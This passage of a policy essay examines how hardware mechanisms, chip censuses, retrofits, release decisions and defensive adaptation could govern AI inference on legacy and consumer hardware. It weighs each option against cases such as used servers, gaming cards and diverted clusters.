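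The 1,000 chips would keep working wherever they were, because a location check cannot switch a chip off. The check also would not expose a cluster of A100s that someone diverted in 2022. It detects diversion by a missing reply, and those chips were never required to send one.

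## Testing hardware-enabled mechanisms

Unlike a location check, a hardware-enabled mechanism could record what a chip ran and stop it. Some designs build these functions into the chip at the factory, and others attach a separate device. Most designers had large training runs in mind, so a design that works well for training may do little to control inference.

### Operating licences that expire

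An operating licence is a kind of prepaid credit for a chip. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe licences that a regulator issues as cryptographic keys and that expire after a set amount of computing. A renewal could work like this:

1. The chip generates a random number, and its owner sends the number to the licensing authority.
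2. If the authority agrees to renew, it signs the number and a new allowance with its secret key.
3. The chip checks the signature with a public key that the manufacturer wired into it. Because the number is new each time, the owner can't use an old licence twice.
4. The chip adds the allowance to a counter, which falls as the chip computes. At zero, the chip stops or slows down.

Ansari's earlier taxonomy, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a design with 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip, each able to halt an essential part of it. At 40,000 transistors per block, the blocks would use 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari doubts that blocks this small leave enough room for defences against an attacker who measures the chip's power use or disturbs its voltage. A cheaper version would use the performance counters that H100s already have, but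 these were designed for debugging and offer little resistance to tampering.

A licence works for inference as well as training, because everything on the chip stops when it runs out. For the same reason, it doesn't reveal what the chip is doing. Smaller allowances wouldn't help much. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations per second, so it would take ten minutes to do all the computing for the largest political campaign that Puri modelled. To interrupt that computing, the authority would have to make every H100 owner renew their licence every few minutes.

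The penalty for an expired licence may also fail to limit inference. In a scheme from RAND, the chip drops to 1% of its computing performance. If only the arithmetic slowed down, training would become impractical, but one person generating text might not notice. At 1%, an H100 could still do enough arithmetic for about 350 tokens per second with a 14-billion-parameter model, and its memory already limits that model to about 240 tokens per second at 8 bits. The user would notice only with long prompts, since processing 32,000 tokens would take a minute and a half. A licence meant to cover inference would have to slow the memory too.

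### Workload classification

Workload classification means using outside signals to work out whether a chip is training a model, running one or doing something else. Classifiers that use power, network and processor measurements from a cooperative data centre have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. It was less clear whether they would still work if the operator tried to fool them.

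More recent experiments address that question by measuring the electric current that a GPU draws, using a Rogowski coil, a sensor that loops around a power cable. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, made 930 five-second recordings of 17 open-weight language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not seen. Training was especially easy to recognise because, unlike inference, it includes a step that updates the weights. They then disguised training as inference in four ways, and tested a detector on each disguise after showing it examples of the other three. The detector caught at least 99% of the training under three of the four disguises.

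Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, taught a detector to recognise permitted work, meaning inference or an idle chip, without any examples of cheating. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained training, even when the operator used one of five disguises. When the operator alternated between training and declared inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, half of them within three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if every GPU produced them that often, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would get more than 1,100 an hour.

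*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests a classifier on measurements that don't slow the chip down. Its data include 59 training jobs disguised as inference or as non-AI work. The practical motivation it cites is a proposed international agreement that would restrict training above certain thresholds and allow inference.

In all these tests, inference counts as harmless. A GPU that wrote fraudulent emails all day would pass, so workload classification can control only training. One advantage for legacy hardware is that the coil needs no support from the chip. A data centre could attach one to a V100 as easily as to a B200, although the detector would probably need new recordings for each type of chip.

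### Attested records of what ran

An attested record comes closer to describing the inference itself. Before a job starts, the machine calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of the software and model it has loaded. The chip signs the hash with an internal key, and an outsider compares it with the hash of a known model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes certificates that could link an answer to the model and prompt that produced it.

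Inference suits this method better than training in one respect. The secure computing modes that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews did not yet cover several GPUs working together, which rules out a frontier training run on thousands of chips, but many useful models fit on one. According to the taxonomy, attested records still need research before governments can rely on them. Ansari's later taxonomy rates attested inference at commercial services more favorably, but puts a hardware certificate for every output five to ten years away.

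An accurate record may still be incomplete. Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Part II* of a series on hardware guarantees that the owner can run other software that leaves no record. Baker and colleagues suggest making the records complete with a permanent form of secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. The chip would need this feature from the beginning, and the owner must be unable to turn it off unnoticed.

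Open-weight models are also hard to identify by fingerprint, because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. A regulator could list the official version of DeepSeek V4-Flash, but each quantized or fine-tuned copy would have a different fingerprint. From an unknown fingerprint alone, the regulator couldn't tell whether the model's owner had removed its safeguards or a dentist's office had adapted it to write appointment reminders.

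### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, combine several of these functions. A small computer called the guarantee processor measures what the AI chip does and checks it against rules, and a tamper-resistant enclosure surrounds the hardware. In the version that Petrie and Aarne consider most robust, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, so it can block transfers as well as record them. It can also sign a statement that the owner followed the rules, without revealing the model or the data. Parties named in advance can approve new rules.

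The guarantee processor is much weaker than the chip it supervises. A Blackwell chip has 192 computing units, and Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be able to repeat the work of one of them, so it could check only a sample of the chip's work. Opening the enclosure either leaves visible damage for an inspector to find or permanently disables the AI chip.

In *Part III*, the last of the series, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest several rules that would apply to inference. A chip might run only approved models with their safeguards switched on, or block certain kinds of dangerous biological data. It could also keep a powerful model's weights within a group of approved machines. But they don't expect a chip to recognise malicious use. A request to find flaws in a program looks the same whether the user wants to repair the program or attack it, and the chip has no reliable information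 about who is asking.

A list of approved models would control inference more directly than any of the other ideas. It would also end most ordinary experimentation with open-weight models on the affected chips, because anyone who fine-tuned a model would need approval for each new version.

FlexHEG is not ready to deploy. There is a prototype that measures power, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that nobody has manufactured the full architecture or tested it against physical attacks. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027.

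Designers have also proposed limiting how many chips can exchange data at high speed. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that communicate only within a fixed group, and chips with an adjustable cap on how many other chips they can communicate with. They intend these limits to still allow small-scale training and inference.

| Design | What it could do about inference | Rating in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Verdict |
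|---|---|---|---|
| Expiring licence | Stop all work on the chip | Near-term using existing commercial features; requires R&D to withstand a state | Inference too, but not yet |
| Workload classification | Recognise inference and let it pass | Deployable with a cooperative operator; near-term against evasion | Training only |
| Attested record | Show which model ran | Requires R&D | Inference too, but not yet |
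| FlexHEG | Allow only approved models, or keep weights on approved machines | Requires R&D | Inference too, but not yet |
| Limit on cluster size | Nothing, if the model fits on one server | Near-term outside the chip; speculative inside it | Training only |

The taxonomy gives a lower rating, "speculative", to the politics of letting a government disable chips remotely. Countries that import such chips would give the exporting country power over their computing.

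### Why inference is harder to check

Baker and colleagues describe six ways for states to check each other's AI work, from chip features and power sensors to whistleblowers and spies. They consider only activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Checking smaller activities would require more precise methods and intrude on modest clusters and even consumer hardware. They see the narrow scope partly as protection against government overreach, but admit that using a frontier model might be dangerous even on a small scale.

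Two thousand chips running for two months provide about 2.9 million chip-hours. Each of Epoch AI's Firefox attacks took roughly 190 chip-hours, or about a day on eight chips. An inspector who could account for 99.9% of the 2.9 million chip-hours still could not rule out 15 such attacks.

Random checks have the same weakness. If an inspector examines one job in every thousand, the chance of finding at least one of n forbidden jobs is

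1 − 0.999^n

The inspector would have a 63% chance of checking at least one forbidden job if there were a thousand of them, and a 1% chance if there were ten. The inspector would also have to recognise the job as forbidden, which is difficult when fraud looks like office correspondence.

Inference is also easy to divide among computers. The chips in a training run must keep exchanging results, so they need fast connections that someone can measure or limit. Computers processing separate prompts don't need to exchange anything, so a group could write 25,000 emails on 50 computers in different towns.

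Tampering is also a bigger problem for inference than for training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that even a state can't afford to open and alter thousands of chips one by one. This is reassuring for training, where an evader needs thousands, but an evader might need only eight for inference. Aarne and Petrie say that a few compromised chips are enough to break rules on deployment or fine-tuning, and that one may be enough to extract a powerful model.

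Baker and colleagues think that chip features and devices that tap the connections between chips might cover small deployments of a frontier model. They are considering a model whose developer encrypts every copy so that only approved chips can read it. Unapproved chips can still read weights that are already public.

### How quickly new chips would replace old ones

Suppose that from a certain date every new data-centre chip carries a mechanism, and that the total stock grows by a factor g each year. If none of the old chips fail, the share without the mechanism after t years is

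uncovered share = g^−t

If the stock doubles every year, the uncovered share falls to 1 ÷ 2^3, or 12.5%, after three years. It would fall faster at Epoch AI's annual growth rates of 2.6-fold for arithmetic and 4.6-fold for agent work.

| Years after the start date | Doubling each year | 2.6-fold growth | 4.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 38% | 22% |
| 2 | 25% | 15% | 4.7% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 5.7% | 1.0% |
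| 4 | 6.3% | 2.2% | 0.2% |

The 2.6-fold rate is the better guide for training, which depends mainly on arithmetic. Growth at that rate can't continue for long, since it would multiply the stock by more than 100 in five years. Petrie and Aarne doubt that it will last beyond 2030, because AI would start to use a significant fraction of the world's electricity. If growth slows, the uncovered share will fall more slowly.

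The absolute amount of hardware without a mechanism hardly falls. The world had more than 15 million H100 equivalents in January 2026. Even if every chip made since then had carried a mechanism, nearly all of that older hardware would still be working without one in 2029. About 1% would have broken down, at the failure rate of the A100s in the Delta supercomputer.

The uncovered chips' share of the world's AI computing power matters for a large training run because the run has to keep up with other developers' runs. Suppose a leading run needs 2% of that computing power. On the start date, the uncovered chips could support 50 such runs. After four years of 2.6-fold annual growth, they make up 2.2% of the total, so an evader would have to collect nearly every old chip in the world. Those chips could still train a model as good as the leading one on the start date, but not a new leading model.

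For small-scale inference, the absolute amount of computing power matters. A used server with eight A100s runs V4-Flash as fast in the fourth year as in the first, however many new chips are sold. If there were 100,000 such servers on the start date, there would be almost as many four years later, even though their share of the world's computing power would have shrunk by a factor of 46.

Each year without a mechanism multiplies the uncovered stock of computing power by 2.6, so starting two years later leaves almost seven times as much permanently uncovered. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. If serious work began in January 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035.

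Petrie and Aarne get a similar range of 3.7 to 7.9 years. They allow one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years before the previous generation stops being useful for frontier development. Those chips can still run open-weight models for years afterwards.

### A census of older chips

Aarne and Petrie expect many chips without flexHEG to remain after a start date, and propose finding them through a census based on chip makers' sales records and any government registers. Officials would register the chips, and inspectors would visit at random to check that the chips were still with their registered owners and not part of a powerful unregistered cluster. Registration is cheap, so the threshold for requiring it could be low. A low threshold would make it easier to extend oversight later if the chips turned out to be more dangerous than expected.

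They think the census could cover a very high proportion of the chips, because a few multinational companies hold most of them in large data centres. That is plausible as a share of computing power, but less so as a share of owners. In January 2026, 1% of the stock was 150,000 H100 equivalents, or the computing power of about 60,000 used servers with eight A100s each. If the census missed that 1%, the missing chips would probably include many in resold machines, since makers' records name the first buyer.

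After the census, the authorities would recall some of the chips and fit them with flexHEG. Others could stay in use without it, but only in clusters below a size limit. An international body could lower that limit if such clusters proved harder to oversee, or more capable, than expected. The limit would stop someone from assembling old chips into a training cluster, but it would not cover a single used server unless it were so low that it also banned ordinary small servers.

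Aarne and Petrie expect the remaining unregistered computing power to be comparable to other marginal sources, such as consumer chips. That would be a success for controls on training, but controls on inference would still miss a great many machines that can each run a useful model.

### The exemption for consumer cards

Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming cards altogether, even though the best ones are not dramatically less powerful than data-centre chips. They argue that large companies and states would be caught using gaming cards at scale, and that too few cards exist for anyone to build a huge cluster without attracting attention. If regulators were still worried, they could put a small tax on general-purpose cards or fast networking to encourage makers to sell more restricted devices, like game consoles.

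They accept that malicious users could still fine-tune and run models on consumer cards, but argue that these users would be unlikely to have the weights of powerful models, because flexHEG would keep the weights on approved machines.

This argument is good when the model is closed and its developer keeps it secure. It fails when someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, which has usually happened within months. FlexHEG on the developer's own machines would then delay, but not prevent, a small user's access to a given capability. Even smaller models that fit on a gaming card may be good enough for many kinds of fraud.

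The argument would be stronger if every leading developer stopped publishing weights, because users would then get no later models unless someone leaked or stole them. Both Chinese and American companies would have to agree to stop, and hardware on gaming cards would not help bring that about.

Aarne and Petrie also defend the exemption on the grounds that recalling the cards people already own would be impractical, so restricting new ones would hardly inconvenience a malicious user. If small amounts of computing proved to be a serious threat, they would rely on police and intelligence agencies. The exemption seems reasonable because a restriction would be burdensome and achieve little, even though gaming cards can do more harm than the argument about weights implies.

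### Retrofitting

Adding a mechanism to an existing machine avoids the wait for new chips. Petrie and Aarne describe several ways to do it:

- A technician could put a guarantee processor into a spare expansion slot, or replace the server's network card or management module with a version that contains one.
- The manufacturer could issue new firmware, the low-level code that runs on the chip, which needs regular authorisation to keep working.
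- Software on the server's ordinary processors could keep signed records, if those processors and the GPU have suitable keys.

Each method has problems on a used server. A network card can monitor the traffic between machines, but a model that fits inside one server sends only prompts and answers through it. The card could also read the GPU's memory directly, which would reveal more, but the owner can remove the card. New firmware works only if the owner installs it, and attackers have defeated signature checks on other devices by disturbing the voltage at the right moment. Signed records are probably impossible on V100s and A100s, as are signed location checks.

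As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne suggest that developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1% to 2% in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with strong support from top leadership. Eight A100s cost about $50,000 in the eBay listing of retired racks, so 5% would be $2,500 per server. That amount would have to cover the device, the enclosure and a visit from someone the regulator trusts. A technician can fit hundreds of devices in one trip to a data centre, but an isolated server needs its own trip.

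Replacing insecure chips costs far more. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and they cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly that many data-centre GPUs in 2023. A government might pay to replace chips at the sites it worries about most, but it is unlikely to pay to replace every old chip.

### Buy-back and certified destruction

A government could offer to buy old chips instead. A million used A100s would cost between $2.8 billion and $9.5 billion at asking prices. The offer would reduce the number of spare machines, because it would attract the owners who valued their chips least, including people with idle or faulty ones. It would not reach the users who matter most, since someone who used a V100 for fraud would have no reason to sell it. If the government paid more than the market price, dealers could also import chips to sell.

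Certified destruction could remove chips before they disperse. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed flexHEG devices to a trusted facility, so that an owner can't report a working chip as broken and keep it. A government could extend this to working chips that lack a mechanism by requiring large cloud companies to destroy the ones they retire. The companies that now wipe and test retired servers could record each chip's serial number and certify that the chip was destroyed. They would have to destroy the processors and memory as well as the boards, because repair shops can move working parts to a new board.

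The owner would lose the resale value, about $22,000 to $76,000 for eight A100s at current asking prices. Universities and small firms would lose a source of cheap computers. The rule would also not affect chips that have already left the cloud companies.

Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of chips from factory to destruction, and suggest that users with few chips could be exempt. This makes sense for finding hidden training clusters, but for inference, the exemption could cover someone who buys a single used server.

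### The five cases

The table assumes a future in which every new data-centre chip has flexHEG with expiring licences, older chips are recorded in a census and consumer cards are exempt. The cloud company and the state-backed group have new chips. The small hosting firm and the buyer of the used server have unretrofitted A100s.

| Case | Identify the holder? | Observe the use? | Stop the use? |
|---|---|---|---|
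| A firm renting current chips from a large cloud | The cloud company, but not its customer | Which model ran, if the rules require a record | Yes, by refusing a licence or blocking the model |
| A small hosting firm renting out older chips | Yes, if the census finds it | Only whether the chips are training, if the firm installs sensors | No |
| The buyer of a used eight-GPU server | Only if the seller updates the register | No | No |
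| A home user with one gaming card | No | No | No |
| A state-backed group with a diverted cluster | The last registered holder, but probably not the group | Not reliably | Yes, unless the group defeats the mechanism |

The mechanism works best at large cloud companies, which can already close a customer's account. It would also add a check on the companies themselves, which could matter if one ignored the rules or wasn't trusted by a foreign government.

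Whether hardware-enabled mechanisms can control a used server depends on when its first owner bought it. An A100 has no such mechanism. But if a cloud company buys a flexHEG server in 2031 and sells it in 2036, the new owner will have to contact the authority for a licence to keep using it. Licences could therefore eventually cover secondhand hardware, including private sales that checks on resellers miss. They would still not cover the legacy chips in use today.

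A licence adds most to location checks in the case of the diverted cluster. If 1,000 new chips disappear on the way to Malaysia, the authority can refuse to renew their licences, and the chips will stop working when their allowances run out. The group could try to break the mechanism on all 1,000, which would be slow and expensive, or on just eight, which would be enough to run a strong open-weight model. If the group had diverted A100s in 2022 instead, it would not need a licence to run them.

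## Choosing what to do about machines no control reaches

Customer checks, location checks and hardware-enabled mechanisms do not reach the home user with one gaming card. They can identify the buyer of a used A100 server only if someone records the sale, and none of them can stop that server from running a model. A government concerned about what people do with such machines has to use other measures.

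Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path from a model to a harm into five stages. A developer creates a capability, and the capability spreads to users. Someone uses it, for example to write deceptive emails to a company's staff. One email works, and the sender gets into the company's files. The sender then sells the files, which does further damage. A government can intervene before any of these stages, which leaves it with five options:

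- influence whether developers publish a model's weights;
- act through the websites and programs that people use to get models;
- protect the things an attacker still needs after running a model;
- use the months before a capability reaches small machines to strengthen defences;
- regulate only large clusters and accept small-scale use.

### Deciding before release

SentinelLABS describes a "governance inversion" in its scan of exposed Ollama machines. The machines were scattered across more than 4,000 networks, but they mostly ran the same few models. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common families, in that order, whether the researchers counted machines, observations or days online. Nobody can supervise each machine, but three companies (Meta, Alibaba and Google) decided to publish the models these machines run most often.

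Release is therefore the last point at which one organisation's decision can affect every machine. Before then, the developer can test whether the model helps with serious attacks and, if it does, keep it on its own servers. The developer can also release the model in stages, starting with a hosted service that filters and logs requests.

A staged release works only while the developer holds the file. Bernardi and colleagues note that Meta's first Llama model leaked a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request. Protection against theft matters for the same reason. Safeguards inside the model are a weak substitute for withholding it, since fine-tuning can remove many of them. Bernardi and colleagues think it is harder to undo unlearning, which trains a model to lose particular knowledge.

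Tests have limits too. Puri warns that they go out of date quickly and that a dishonest developer could tune a model to do badly on them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a government testing requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep pace with every frontier release. After a model is tested, someone may also find a technique that makes the same weights much more dangerous.

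The larger difficulty is that several developers can publish comparable models, and one release is enough. If each of n developers independently withholds a dangerous model with probability p, the chance that all of them do so is

p^n

If five developers are each 90% likely to withhold it, the chance that all five do is 0.9^5, or 59%. With ten developers, it is 35%. The concentration SentinelLABS found shows which models people prefer, but they could switch to another family if one of the three companies stopped publishing.

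The developers also answer to different governments. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Chinese laboratories are now the default source of open weights worldwide. The best American open model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, so an American ban on publishing weights would not delay the most capable open models. Just Security argues that such a ban would push governments, universities and start-ups around the world towards Chinese models.

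### The case for publishing weights

Withholding weights would also disadvantage people who pose no danger. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists what people gain by running a model on their own hardware: their sensitive data stays with them, they can adapt the model freely, and they know the same version will remain available.

Customers who depend on a vendor for a model can lose access to it, as happened in June 2026. The US Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it temporarily disabled both models for all customers, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. A hospital or software company running an open-weight model on its own server would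 have kept access to it.

In July, Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 200 other organisations signed Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argue that open models let small firms build products without paying frontier prices and let outside researchers look for faults. They accept that developers can't control weights after release, but say that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Many signatories have a commercial interest in openness. Nvidia sells the chips, and Hugging Face, Ollama and LM Studio distribute models or the software to run them.

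Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has the opposite interest and did not sign. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a ban and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and says the tests would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

The two sides therefore agree more than the public argument suggests. They differ on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei, like Puri, doubts that it does in biology, because vaccines take a long time to make and distribute. The answer could easily be different for software, so a single rule for all open models would be hard to justify.

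### What current laws and bills cover

Few measures in force deal directly with open release, and the voluntary American framework for testing models before release excludes open models. Ramkumar (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework applies only to closed American models with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Tech Policy Press published a response arguing that open models should not be banned, but that there is no reason to exempt them from risk reduction.

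Three federal proposals would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model bill on liability.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it means for open release |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Developers of the most capable models must assess them, whether or not they publish the weights |
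| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers above the threshold have disclosure and reporting duties, but need no approval |
| White House framework | In use, voluntary | American open-weight models are exempt |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators would test models, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |
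| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | The government could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |
| Future of Life Institute's model bill | Proposal | Developers would be strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophic harm for five years after publishing weights |

A power to block releases is more valuable for open weights than for hosted models, because a company can switch off a hosted model later. But most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment. If it became law in January 2027, its tests would start in mid-2028. If open models trail closed ones by about four months, people could by then download models as capable as the closed models of early 2028.

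Definitions can also create gaps. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would count a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeds $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A well-funded start-up that gives its models away might have almost no revenue and so fall outside the definition.

The threat of liability may make an American company more careful, but a victim would struggle to collect damages from a developer in another country. The five-year period also gives small open-source projects reason to worry about versions of a model they have never seen. Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, notes that safety rules often assume one company controls a product after release. In California, open-source developers persuaded lawmakers to change several bills for this reason.

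American courts may limit all of these powers. It is unclear whether model weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building constitutional protections into any licensing system either way.

### Distribution sites and popular software

Most people download a model from a site such as Hugging Face, often as a compressed copy made by a volunteer, or through a program such as Ollama, rather than directly from the developer. The companies behind these services could refuse to list a model, ask for a verified account before a download, or remove copies whose makers advertise that they have stripped out the safeguards.

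This would mostly affect people with little technical skill. Solaiman and colleagues point out that easy-to-use interfaces give many more people access to models, including malicious people who couldn't otherwise use them. Someone who can install software from source code and find a file on another site would lose only a little time.

Withdrawing an AI tool can achieve little once people have copies. The creator of DeepNude, an app that made fake nude images, took it offline within days in 2019, but Puri reports that clones of the original model still exist and contribute to sexual blackmail.

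Rules on hosting would also fall mainly on legitimate businesses. *Lawfare* describes a debate in which some have raised making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and the Treasury Secretary has said that sanctions are "on the table". Amodei objects that bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so banning those businesses from using the models does nothing about misuse. Export controls on downloads would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wants a model, which would end open access. A *Just Security* article on software exports adds that these controls would do little about domestic misuse.

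Changing popular software is a more promising way to protect people who aren't trying to hide anything. If Ollama required a password whenever an owner opened a machine to the internet, new installations would be much harder for strangers to hijack, and the company wouldn't need to know who its users are. SentinelLABS also recommends a process for reporting flaws in models after release. Nearly half of the machines used the same 4-bit file format, so a flaw in how software handles that format could affect many of them, and an update could protect those whose owners install it.

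### Bottlenecks after the model has run

A model produces text, images, sound or code, and most serious harms require more than that. In Puri's example, a model might describe the molecular structure of a virus, but someone still has to make the virus in a laboratory.

Companies that sell made-to-order DNA can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, included rules for such screening. Screening works whether the customer used a closed model, a model running on a gaming card, or a textbook. For a legitimate laboratory, it means some paperwork and an occasional delay. It fails if a supplier doesn't screen its orders, or if the ordered sequence doesn't resemble that of any known dangerous organism.

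The comparison with nuclear weapons supports this approach. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, nuclear non-proliferation has taken a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It was partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. A downloaded model has no such bottleneck, but making a pathogen still requires materials and equipment. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* concludes that safeguards modelled on nuclear verification are no longer enough, now that capable models can run on local hardware.

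Payments are the equivalent bottleneck for fraud. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion in losses from fraudulent business emails in 2023. A company can protect itself by calling a known number before it sends money to a new account. Because the company places the call, a cloned voice doesn't help the fraudster. This check delays some genuine payments, but nobody has to inspect a computer to enforce it.

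Political campaigns by automated accounts are limited mainly by access to accounts. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that social media companies verify that users are human. Checking where a connection comes from is unreliable, because websites tend to trust home internet addresses, and SentinelLABS warns that attackers can route their traffic through exposed machines in ordinary households. Stronger checks, such as identity documents, would require every user to give up some privacy.

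Some harms have no remaining step that controls could usefully block. For example, someone who makes a fake nude image of a classmate needs only a photograph and a way to send the result.

Protecting bottlenecks also takes a lot of coordination. Puri calls finding and securing all the critical points in so many industries a formidable challenge. The International Center for Law & Economics still expects AI security to eventually resemble fraud prevention more than arms control, because attackers will eventually get the computing power they need.

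### Using the time before a capability spreads

Bernardi and colleagues call measures at these later stages adaptation, as with climate change, where governments build flood defences as well as cutting emissions. Adaptation can make a harmful use harder, reduce the chance that it succeeds, or limit the damage if it does. For an attack on a power grid, this could mean better intruder detection, AI tools for defenders, and spare equipment with a plan for quick repairs.

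In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner argues that controls can't indefinitely restrict a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid, because matching any given level of performance gets much cheaper over time. Controls can still keep track of the frontier, where training the best model costs more each year and a developer needs a huge cluster. Toner compares the falling cost of a fixed capability to a world in which a bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

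Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. Delaying open releases can lengthen it, and so can better forecasts, since defenders can start earlier if they know what is coming. The buffer is useful if

time to develop a defence + time to put it in place < time until attackers have the capability

Toner wrote that something that needs a world-class cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. By the end of 2026, the lag for general ability was probably between ten months and a year, so defenders have less time than Toner assumed.

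The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Mozilla's head start gave it time to develop fixes for Firefox, but an open model could exploit the flaws before the fixes reached users.

Cryptography provides an ongoing test. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and withheld their methods. Hashim and colleagues report that the National Security Agency urged "immediate" action to upgrade cryptographic standards. The replacement standards already exist and only need to be installed, but the two companies don't expect to finish their own switch until the first half of 2027. If open models could repeat the work four months after the announcement, in April 2027, many slower organisations would still be exposed. Open models could take longer, since the discoveries came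 from models that nobody outside the companies can use.

In biology, even a fast defence takes longer to develop than the lag. Despite exceptional funding, the first Covid-19 vaccine received American authorisation 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and distribution took much longer. Toner's suggestions therefore include preparations that don't depend on knowing the exact pathogen, such as stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring disease.

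Adaptation places little burden on people who use open models, because it restricts none of them. The burden falls instead on hospitals, water companies and software makers, many of which will not act unless a government helps them or requires them to. Toner also accepts that the strategy could fail if AI advances so quickly that several threats arrive at once, or if a new technique suddenly improves models that people have already downloaded.

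### Regulating large clusters only

The last option is to concentrate on large clusters and leave small machines alone. Bernardi and colleagues call government oversight of ever-smaller actors "difficult and undesirable". Toner similarly thinks export controls can limit how many organisations build world-class clusters but are useless against someone with eight GPUs in a basement.

A registration rule for large clusters affects few companies and, at least in principle, covers the state-backed group with a diverted cluster. Home users, universities and small firms keep their privacy. Regulators can also spend their limited staff time on cases where one violation involves thousands of chips.

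Controls on large clusters may also affect small machines indirectly, by slowing the training of new open-weight models that those machines could run. Amodei argues that restricting chip sales to China slows the training of powerful models beyond the reach of American law, including those that developers later publish. Distillation limits this effect by reducing the number of chips a developer needs.

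Accepting small-scale use is reasonable if each misuse does limited damage and the police, banks or platforms can respond. It is much harder to defend if one incident could kill thousands of people. Puri notes that designing a pathogen might need very little computing, so a government could not detect the work from the size of the cluster. A government that chooses this option should therefore decide which harms it is accepting, and revise that decision when small models improve.

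### One capability at three dates

Suppose that on 5 December 2026 a company releases a closed model that can turn flaws in a common hospital software system into working attacks. An open-weight model with the same ability follows four months later, and a version that runs on a single gaming card follows 10 to 12 months after the closed model.

| Date | Who can use the capability | What can still be done |
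|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2026 | Customers of the closed model's developer | The developer can filter requests and close accounts. Other developers can test their models and withhold the weights. The software maker can start fixing flaws. |
| 5 April 2027 | Anyone who can rent or buy a powerful server | Distribution sites can refuse to list the model, and compute providers can check customers. Hospitals can install updates and isolate old equipment. |
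| October to December 2027 | Anyone with a suitable gaming card | Hospitals can still install updates and prepare to recover from attacks. Police can investigate. |

Suppose also that the software maker needs two months to find and fix the flaws, and most hospitals need another six months to install the update. These hospitals finish on 5 August 2027, before the gaming-card version exists but four months after the open weights appear. During those four months, an attacker needs a powerful server and will probably rent one, so customer checks at compute providers are worth having even though they don't cover gaming cards.

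The government could close the gap by persuading every developer with a comparable model to wait until August, which would require agreement with China, or by paying for technicians so that hospitals install the update in two months instead of six. The second is probably easier, since it depends only on domestic institutions and doesn't delay anyone's use of open models. The size of the gap also depends on the lag. In cybersecurity the lag has been as long as seven months, which would put the open release in July and leave a gap of only one month.

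The decision changes if the capability is helping a novice make a dangerous virus and the defence is a vaccine that takes two years. The vaccine would be ready in December 2028, 20 months after the release of the open weights and at least a year after the version that runs on gaming cards. No realistic amount of extra money would close that gap. Until then, the government would have to rely on DNA screening and controls on laboratory materials. It would also have a much stronger reason to seek a delay in release, even if the delay placed a heavy burden on legitimate users.
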